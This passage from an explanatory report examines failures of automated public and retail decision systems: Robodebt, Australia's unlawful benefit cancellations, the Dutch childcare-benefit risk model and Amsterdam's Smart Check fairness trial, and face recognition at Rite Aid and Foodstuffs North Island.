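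The government agreed to the first settlement in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, which led to a second settlement that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people registered for a share. They could choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expected to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments from the middle of 2028. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to protect the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

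No one will be prosecuted as a result of the NACC's investigation. The NACC found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, but it concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case. Statements made to its investigators could not be used in court.

### The law changed and the software stayed the same

The next failure also involved Services Australia, as DHS is now called. Australians on unemployment benefit must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018, a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason. They can lose one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and then have the payment cancelled, after which they must wait four weeks and reapply.

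Until 2022, an official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the failure. If the person had none, the law required the official to impose the penalty. The official recorded the failure on the computer, and at the third penalty the software cancelled the payment. This was consistent with the law, which left no further decision to make at that point.

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling payments. Officials now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when a person had no reasonable excuse. Someone might, for example, miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day. The software had no step for this decision and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains.

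An official looked at every case before the software acted, so the process resembled human review. But officials answered only the question about the excuse, and the software did not let them consider the rest of the decision. Counting the people involved would not have revealed this problem.

The legal requirement changed here but the software did not, whereas NATS lost a useful check when its supplier rewrote the flight-plan software. Several people had a chance to notice the mismatch. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had the law drafted, believed the new wording would only reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and its lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". After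 that meeting, DEWR wrote that the agencies had identified no effects on Services Australia's work. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Testing did not catch the error either. Finding it required comparing the software with the new law, but DEWR checked the software against its business rules, the written instructions for what it should do. Nobody had updated those rules to match the new law, so a program that followed them perfectly would pass while breaking the law. Services Australia had a separate process for finding decisions without legal support, but its staff assumed that the automatic step was lawful.

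Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department formally asked for advice almost six weeks later, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. By then it had made 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. If it made them at a steady rate, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' first warning.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023 but thought the department had enough information to do so by March 2024. That seems fair, though it may be too generous to the department. A pause would have delayed a few penalties that the government could impose later, whereas a cancellation could leave someone without money for food or rent. Because the potential harms were so unequal, even a moderate chance that the decisions were unlawful was a good reason to stop.

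Another 45 people lost payments after the July pause under a different provision, which applies to people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024 but did not inform the Ombudsman's office of the wider problem until late November.

### The Ombudsman's two reports

The August 2025 report found that both agencies had acted unlawfully. It also criticised DEWR for failing to create a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that the same 2022 law required. DEWR had drafted the framework but postponed it after the Royal Commission so that it would match the rules for all automated decisions that the government was planning in response to Robodebt.

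In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte could not give assurance that the computer system's decisions were sound. It found that the system was increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. As early as April 2020, DEWR's technology staff had found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the system's penalty stage too long.

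The Commonwealth Ombudsman's December 2025 report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined who was affected and how DEWR compensated them. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those whose payments the agencies had unlawfully cancelled, compared with 16 percent of people using the employment service. DEWR had repaid $872,963.80 to 604 people by 1 December. The average repayment of about $1,445 was close to four weeks of the basic benefit, so it probably covered little beyond the missing payments.

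The Ombudsman called this compensation process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove their losses, even though the government had made the error. Robodebt had also required people to produce old records. The report also found that officials overturned many decisions made by the private companies that manage job seekers for the government. During the penalty stage, the software automatically suspended payments before people could explain themselves. The Ombudsman suggested first giving them five days to do so.

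The figure of 964 covers one legal provision. Economic Justice Australia, a group that campaigns on welfare law, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. This estimate appears in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement that also says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules for people who do not reconnect. A total in the hundreds of thousands is therefore possible, but the number of cancellations does not show how many were unlawful.

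### Penalties return in October 2026

According to DEWR, the government restarted two parts of the system on 26 October 2026. It can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect within four weeks, and suspend them when people refuse suitable work. The 45 people who wrongly lost their payments in 2024 lost them under the reconnection rule.

The provision behind the 964 cases remains paused, probably until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the head of DEWR, promises human involvement in important decisions, and discretion where the law requires it. He said that no penalty would return until he was satisfied that the software and the decisions would comply with the law, so the department responsible for the earlier failure also decides when it has fixed it.

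DEWR started inviting compensation claims in October, so some people may face new penalties before they are compensated for old ones. It consulted the public on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September, but the framework was not yet in force when the cancellations resumed. Advocacy groups said that DEWR had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions, and that callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours. The safeguard depends on people explaining themselves within four weeks, and such long waits make that harder.

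### Was Robodebt mainly a failure of technology?

There is a good case that law and politics mattered more than the software. The software did the calculation officials wanted, and lawyers had questioned that calculation before anyone built the online system. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version in which staff raised debts from the tax office's figures when people did not respond. Staff who followed the same instructions would have produced the same false debts. Better software would not have helped while officials were hiding the legal problem.

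Focusing on the technology may even have protected the scheme. A Senate committee chapter reprinted by barnoldlaw (2022) notes that much of the early criticism concerned the automated processes and online systems. The Ombudsman's 2017 report also dealt with technical problems and did not address the legal one, which allowed ministers to promise improvements and continue the scheme.

The calculation could not have harmed so many people so quickly without automation. The old process included a conversation in which an officer might learn that someone had lost their job halfway through the year. Without that conversation, the government could send 20,000 letters a week, but it lost the easiest way to discover that the average was wrong. The Royal Commission called removing people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes.

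The benefit cancellations are evidence against a purely political explanation. The Ombudsman traced them to hurried work and mistaken assumptions, and did not accuse anyone of hiding legal advice to save money. Politics best explains why Robodebt began and lasted, but automation explains much of its scale. Replacing the dishonest officials but keeping the same process would still risk unlawful decisions, because honest officials can also leave unlawful software running if nobody is responsible for checking it against the law.

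### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems.

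Publishing the rules would help, though it might not have stopped Robodebt. By December 2016, outsiders understood averaging well enough to explain to the minister why it was wrong, but they had no way to make DHS stop. An auditor that can only report its findings could meet the same resistance as the tribunal, unless the law also requires a department to suspend a system when there is serious doubt that it is lawful.

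More than three years after the inquiry reported, the government had not introduced such a law. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the work. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill. The bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). With some exceptions, it would also stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. That rule addresses the error behind the 964 cancellations, though an agency would still have to notice when a change in the law makes a decision discretionary.

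The Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on a bill of its own. The Attorney-General's Department said it was still consulting. A private member's bill has little chance without government support, and OPAX recorded no vote on this one.

Australia's freedom of information law already requires agencies to disclose that they automate decisions, but in August 2026 the country's information commissioner said that only four of 23 agencies authorised to do so had disclosed it (MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026)). New duties under the Privacy Act begin on 10 December.

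Meanwhile, the government has tried to automate more decisions. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. The bill allowed software to make even discretionary decisions and reduced the protections that usually apply when a person makes them. According to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), Parliament passed it in August, about two weeks before Chaney introduced her bill to restrict such automation.

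## Government: Dutch models for detecting welfare fraud

Two Dutch systems learned from past cases which benefit applications were likely to contain errors, whereas Robodebt applied one simple rule to everyone. The national tax authority began using a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013, and the model became part of a scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. The city of Amsterdam designed its own model, Smart Check, to avoid the same faults, but dropped it in 2023 after a short live trial. Both models only selected applications for closer examination, and a person made the final decision.

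### How the tax authority scored parents

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so a parent whose application contains a mistake can end up owing money. According to the director of the benefits department, the model was meant to catch mistakes before large debts built up.

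*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each month the software used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores. The tax authority said that, in principle, officials also checked every application above 0.8. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

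One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign countries. Being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high one by itself. Dutch law sets extra conditions for foreigners, but these mainly concern lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator. A foreign parent with a valid residence permit therefore looked just as risky as one with no right to the benefit.

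The finance minister later said that the indicator was based on what earlier checks had found. Those findings were weak evidence, because officials who check foreigners more closely will find more of their mistakes, and a model trained on the results will rate foreigners as riskier. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, and might well have kept it otherwise.

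A high score could delay payment while an official checked the application, often by asking for documents. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score, so could not tell whether it came from something odd in the application or from a foreign passport. Knowing that software flagged a case, but not why, invites automation bias. The tax authority also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves, which gave it a motive to confirm suspicions.

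### How a missing signature became a ruinous debt

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), drawing partly on a parliamentary inquiry, describes the recovery rules that determined the consequences of a check. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they paid late or incompletely, or if the childcare contract lacked a signature, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit and stop future payments.

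Low-income families faced the largest debts because the government reimbursed a larger share of their childcare costs. Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. At the top rate of 96 percent, the government pays €11,520 and the family pays €480. If the family pays €100 less than its share, it may have to repay all €11,520. A high-income family with the same costs, reimbursed at 33.3 percent, would have to repay about €4,000 for the same lapse.

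A second rule made these debts harder to repay. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent owed more than €3,000 in total, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authority automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking the parent's intent. Parents with this label had to repay the whole sum at once instead of in instalments. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

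Some families lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they could not correct a mistake or supply a missing document.

### What the model did and what people did without it

The model influenced whom officials checked, while the recovery rules determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. If the tax authority had chosen applications at random but kept the rules, parents would still have faced ruin over missing signatures, though foreigners would have been at no greater risk than others. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing €100, a wrong flag would usually have meant a delay and some paperwork.

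Manual searches for organised fraud caused separate harm. From 2013, a team known as CAF investigated suspected fraud, often at childcare agencies, and looked up the nationalities of the parents involved. According to Amnesty International, one alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. CAF sometimes consulted parents' risk scores, but the tax authority said CAF did not use the model to choose its cases. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that officials could see applicants' second nationalities but denied that they had used this information to select people.

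The model probably selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,200 in six years. Over a similar period, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review. The comparison is rough because checking every score above 0.8 could have meant more than 100 cases in some months.

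Amnesty International also blamed the model for only part of the harm. Its main charge was discrimination, and the evidence for that is strong. The government replied that considering whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. That reply is unconvincing because the model gave people higher risk scores if they lacked Dutch nationality, whatever nationality they had.

### The inquiries and the fines

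In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to decide whom to check. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator's staff inspected the benefits system that same month and saw second nationalities on the screen. A regulator that relies on written answers may miss what an inspection would reveal. The Australian officials behind Robodebt also misled a watchdog in 2017, and both schemes continued.

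In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and unlawfully used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. It judged both uses discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings and acknowledged that foreigners had been more likely to face a manual check. According to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), the regulator imposed another fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate database of fraud suspicions, which contained incorrect data and had no legal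 basis. Both fines were for misusing personal data and did not address the recovery rules, which probably did more of the financial damage.

### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It has now finished nearly all the full assessments of individual cases and is dealing with claims for further damages, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

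The government wants everyone entitled to further damages to have an offer by the end of 2027, but it may miss this target. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675. In questions to the government, the member of parliament Moinat put the wait before the foundation takes up a claim at 180 days (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). In October the government proposed a law to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

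The scheme has also paid many people who were not victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). These parents received €30,000 or more each, a total of at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

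Children's claims remain unresolved. In September EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that, despite a promise, the government would not for now review the files of all affected children whom authorities had taken into care. In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children. On 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling.

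### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first check, send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real problems.

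The city gave the code and results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender, age and postcode, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The tax authority's officials could not see this with their own model. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

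The training data had two weaknesses. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. The labels also depended on staff's judgement, so the model could learn their biases.

The city first tried Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model had no data on nationality or gender, so other facts about the applicants must have acted as proxies for them.

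The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why one model can be both fair and unfair

Whether a model is biased depends partly on how one counts its mistakes. Suppose a model screens two groups of 200 applicants, A and B, and real problems are more common in group A.

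| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a real problem | 100 | 40 |
| Applicants without a problem | 100 | 160 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 32 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of problem-free applicants flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 10% | 4% |

An investigator could reasonably call the model fair, because it finds 80 percent of the real problems in each group and its flags are equally reliable for both. But innocent applicants in group A are four times as likely to be investigated as innocent applicants in group B, which they could reasonably call unfair.

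The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of applicants in a group who have a real problem, *d* the share of those problems that the model finds, and *w* the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of problem-free applicants it flags is then *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × *w* / (1 − *w*). If *d* and *w* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, this share must differ between the groups unless the model makes no wrong flags or finds no problems.

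Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off in saying that, when the groups differ in this way, reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. In the example, the model could flag only 25 people in group A, 20 correctly and 5 wrongly. Both groups would then have the same share of wrong flags, and problem-free applicants in both would face the same risk of being flagged. But the model would find only 20 percent of the real problems in group A, compared with 80 percent in group B, so the inequality would shift to a third measure.

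Two measures of bias gave opposite results for the first version of Smart Check. Among applicants without a problem, it flagged 44 percent of foreigners and 26 percent of Dutch citizens, which suggests a bias against foreigners. But 40 percent of its flags on Dutch citizens were wrong, compared with 33 percent for foreigners, which suggests a bias against Dutch citizens.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This gave more weight to the burden on applicants than to the reliability of each flag. That priority is reasonable because an investigation can distress even someone who has done nothing wrong, but it is a political choice that the city could not settle with data.

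### The correction and the live pilot

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities who had real problems and to people with non-Western nationalities who had none. It gave the other cases less weight. This weakened the link between real problems and proxies for nationality in the data.

The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the earlier applications, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

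The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. People flagged by the model could now face real investigations. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners.

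| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, earlier applications | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The excess flags probably came from the threshold. A threshold that suits data in which half the cases are problematic will flag too many people when problems are much rarer, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have gone too far because new applicants differed from those in the old data. Chance may also have contributed, since there were so few applications.

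The published accounts disagree about whether a person also reviewed each application during the pilot. Pulitzer Center says a person did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could not compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot could show that the model was biased but not whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants better.

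The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 and later said that a pilot with such a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

### Should Amsterdam have tried?

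One view is that the pilot served its purpose. The model had passed its test on earlier applications, and only live use revealed that the correction had failed. The city had promised in the public algorithm register on Overheid.nl to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It did so after a few months, whereas the tax authority used nationality in its model for about five years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that finding a good system takes trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers.

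Some people faced real investigations because of a model the city was still testing, which weakens this defence. The first trial had shown that the city could test without consequences for applicants. It could have run the corrected model on new applications without using its results, while caseworkers made the decisions. That would probably have revealed the same faults at less risk to applicants, though it would have taken more staff time.

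Others think the city should never have tried. De Zwart questions whether a government may use past behaviour to judge what people will do next, and would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city had already removed some variables at the council's request, but continued the experiment despite its objections.

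A right to appeal may not overcome such distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

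The pilot is good evidence for testing a model on live cases before relying on it, but it does little to support this kind of scoring. Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, despite years of work and more safeguards than most such projects have. De Zwart's objection would still apply to a more accurate version, because it too would single people out for resembling others who had made mistakes.

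Ending the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that returning to them was also a decision, though the city did not treat it as one. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published their investigation.

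## Retail: face recognition at Rite Aid and at Foodstuffs North Island

Shop staff who receive a face recognition alert have only a few minutes to act before the customer leaves, whereas Dutch officials checking a flagged benefit application could ask for documents before deciding. A mistake by shop staff can also lead them to accuse an innocent person in public. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had staff with little training handle these alerts between 2012 and 2020, and a court order later banned it from using the technology for five years. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, required two trained people to check each match in a 2024 trial, and the country's Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law.

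### From a watchlist photo to a confrontation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but settled, so no court tested them. Many of the allegations are based on the company's own records.

According to the FTC (2023), the system began with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, mostly suspected of shoplifting or other crimes in Rite Aid's stores. Staff took their pictures from security footage or with phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

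Cameras captured the faces of customers as they entered or walked around a store. The software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for any match. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its supplier, staff received an alert on a company phone. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

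For some entries, Rite Aid told staff only to watch the person and offer customer service. For others, it told them to call the police about someone potentially violent. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid told staff to act only if they believed the match was correct, so in principle a person reviewed each match before anyone acted on it.

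In practice the review was weak. Rite Aid's policy was to give staff one or two hours of training, but the company almost never confirmed that they had received it. The training covered how to use the software and add people to the watchlist, but not how to compare two faces. Staff were instructed to call out the listed person's name before asking them to leave, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name. Staff also went beyond their instructions. When the instruction in an alert was to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

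In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after an alert matched her with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Anyone who compared the two pictures should have seen the mistake. This looks like an extreme case of automation bias. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and ordered staff not to mention it, so people who were wrongly accused were unlikely to learn why.

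### What Rite Aid did not measure

Over five days, a single watchlist picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. Staff asked some customers to leave because of these alerts. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3 percent of these alerts, and marked all of those as bad matches.

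Rite Aid could have caught many such errors without knowing anything about face recognition. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts came too soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city for both to be plausibly correct. A simple rule comparing times and places could have suspended the entries that triggered them. The rule would have worked like the check in the original British flight-plan software, which detected an impossible result without identifying its cause.

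The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy, before or after launch. In its contract, the first supplier disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not count the false alerts. When it changed suppliers, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy, although by then it knew or should have known that false alerts were common.

Poor pictures added to the problem. Rite Aid's standards called for even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned to the camera, but staff regularly added pictures in which the face was blurry, dark or partly hidden. One employee told a supplier that most of the pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because much of the crime happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

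The second supplier's software let staff record the outcome of each alert, including "Bad Match". Rite Aid required this but did not enforce it, and staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC could therefore show that there were thousands of false alerts, but not what share of alerts were false.

Some communities faced more of this risk than others. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. Alerts were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for people with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence of bias is indirect because the FTC compared scores instead of counting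 errors, but Rite Aid had not recorded outcomes, so there was little else to compare. An internal presentation arguing for expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

### Why alerts about rare people are mostly wrong

Most face recognition alerts can be wrong for the same reason that most fraud alerts can be. The people a shop looks for can be even rarer among its visitors than fraudulent payments are among all payments. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop, two of them are on its list, and the software catches 90 percent of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

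| | Visitors | Share flagged | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Not on the watchlist | 9,998 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 11.8 |

Only 1.8 of the 11.8 alerts, or about 15 percent, are right, so staff who trusted every alert would confront ten innocent people for about every two offenders. In general, the share of alerts that are right is *d* × *r* / (*d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of visitors on the list, *d* is the share of them that the software catches, and *f* is the share of other visitors it wrongly flags.

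Reducing false alerts improves this result far more than catching more offenders does. If the software caught both offenders, still only 17 percent of alerts would be right. If a higher threshold cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.01 percent, about 62 percent of alerts would be right, even if the share of offenders caught fell to 80 percent.

A shorter watchlist also helps, because the software compares each visitor with every picture on it. Suppose each comparison with a stranger's picture has a one in ten million chance of a false match. With 10,000 pictures, about 0.1 percent of innocent visitors would trigger an alert, as in the table. With 100 pictures, only about 0.001 percent would. If the same two offenders were on the shorter list, about 95 percent of alerts would be right. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a few bad pictures can cause hundreds. Even so, Rite Aid increased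 the chance that the software would wrongly flag any given customer by pressing staff to add as many people as possible and using the pictures across the country.

### The ban and Rite Aid's objections

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid and its successors from using face recognition in shops, pharmacies or online stores for five years, until early 2029. It also requires Rite Aid to delete the customer images it had collected for the system and any algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the allegations.

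The order sets conditions for other biometric surveillance, and for face recognition after the ban. Rite Aid would have to test a system under realistic conditions before using it and every year afterwards, train staff about automation bias, and record whether each alert was right and how staff responded. At least once a month, it would have to remove any picture linked to two or more wrong results. Under this last rule, Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx picture at the first review after staff reported two bad matches.

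Rite Aid said that the allegations concerned a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores, and that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. The claim that it had already stopped is relevant to whether a ban was still needed. The claim that this was a limited pilot is less persuasive, because Rite Aid did not measure the results, and the FTC's complaint, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, covers hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020.

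The ban now has little practical effect. Rite Aid went bankrupt twice and closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

### The New Zealand trial

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 shops, including the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. It had used face recognition since at least 2018, and in 2022 the consumer group Consumer NZ found it in 29 stores. The deputy privacy commissioner said at the time that the company did not appear to have recorded whether the technology kept people safe, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* explains that the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a proper trial and monitored it.

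The Foodstuffs North Island trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it. The lists were for people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, particularly violent offenders, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. When the software found a match, two trained staff members had to verify it. If it found none, it deleted the image almost immediately.

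The software scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting a person again each time it scanned them, and deleted 99.999 percent of them within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, about 69 percent. Some of the other 534 may have been correct, because the stores' notes did not always make the outcome clear.

During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90 to 92.5 percent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* explains that this reduced the chance of misidentification and the risk that staff would accept a match because "computer says yes". The threshold has since risen to 93 percent, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The threshold sets how closely two images must match, not what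 share of alerts will be correct. It was never below 90 percent during the trial, but staff confirmed only 69 percent of alerts.
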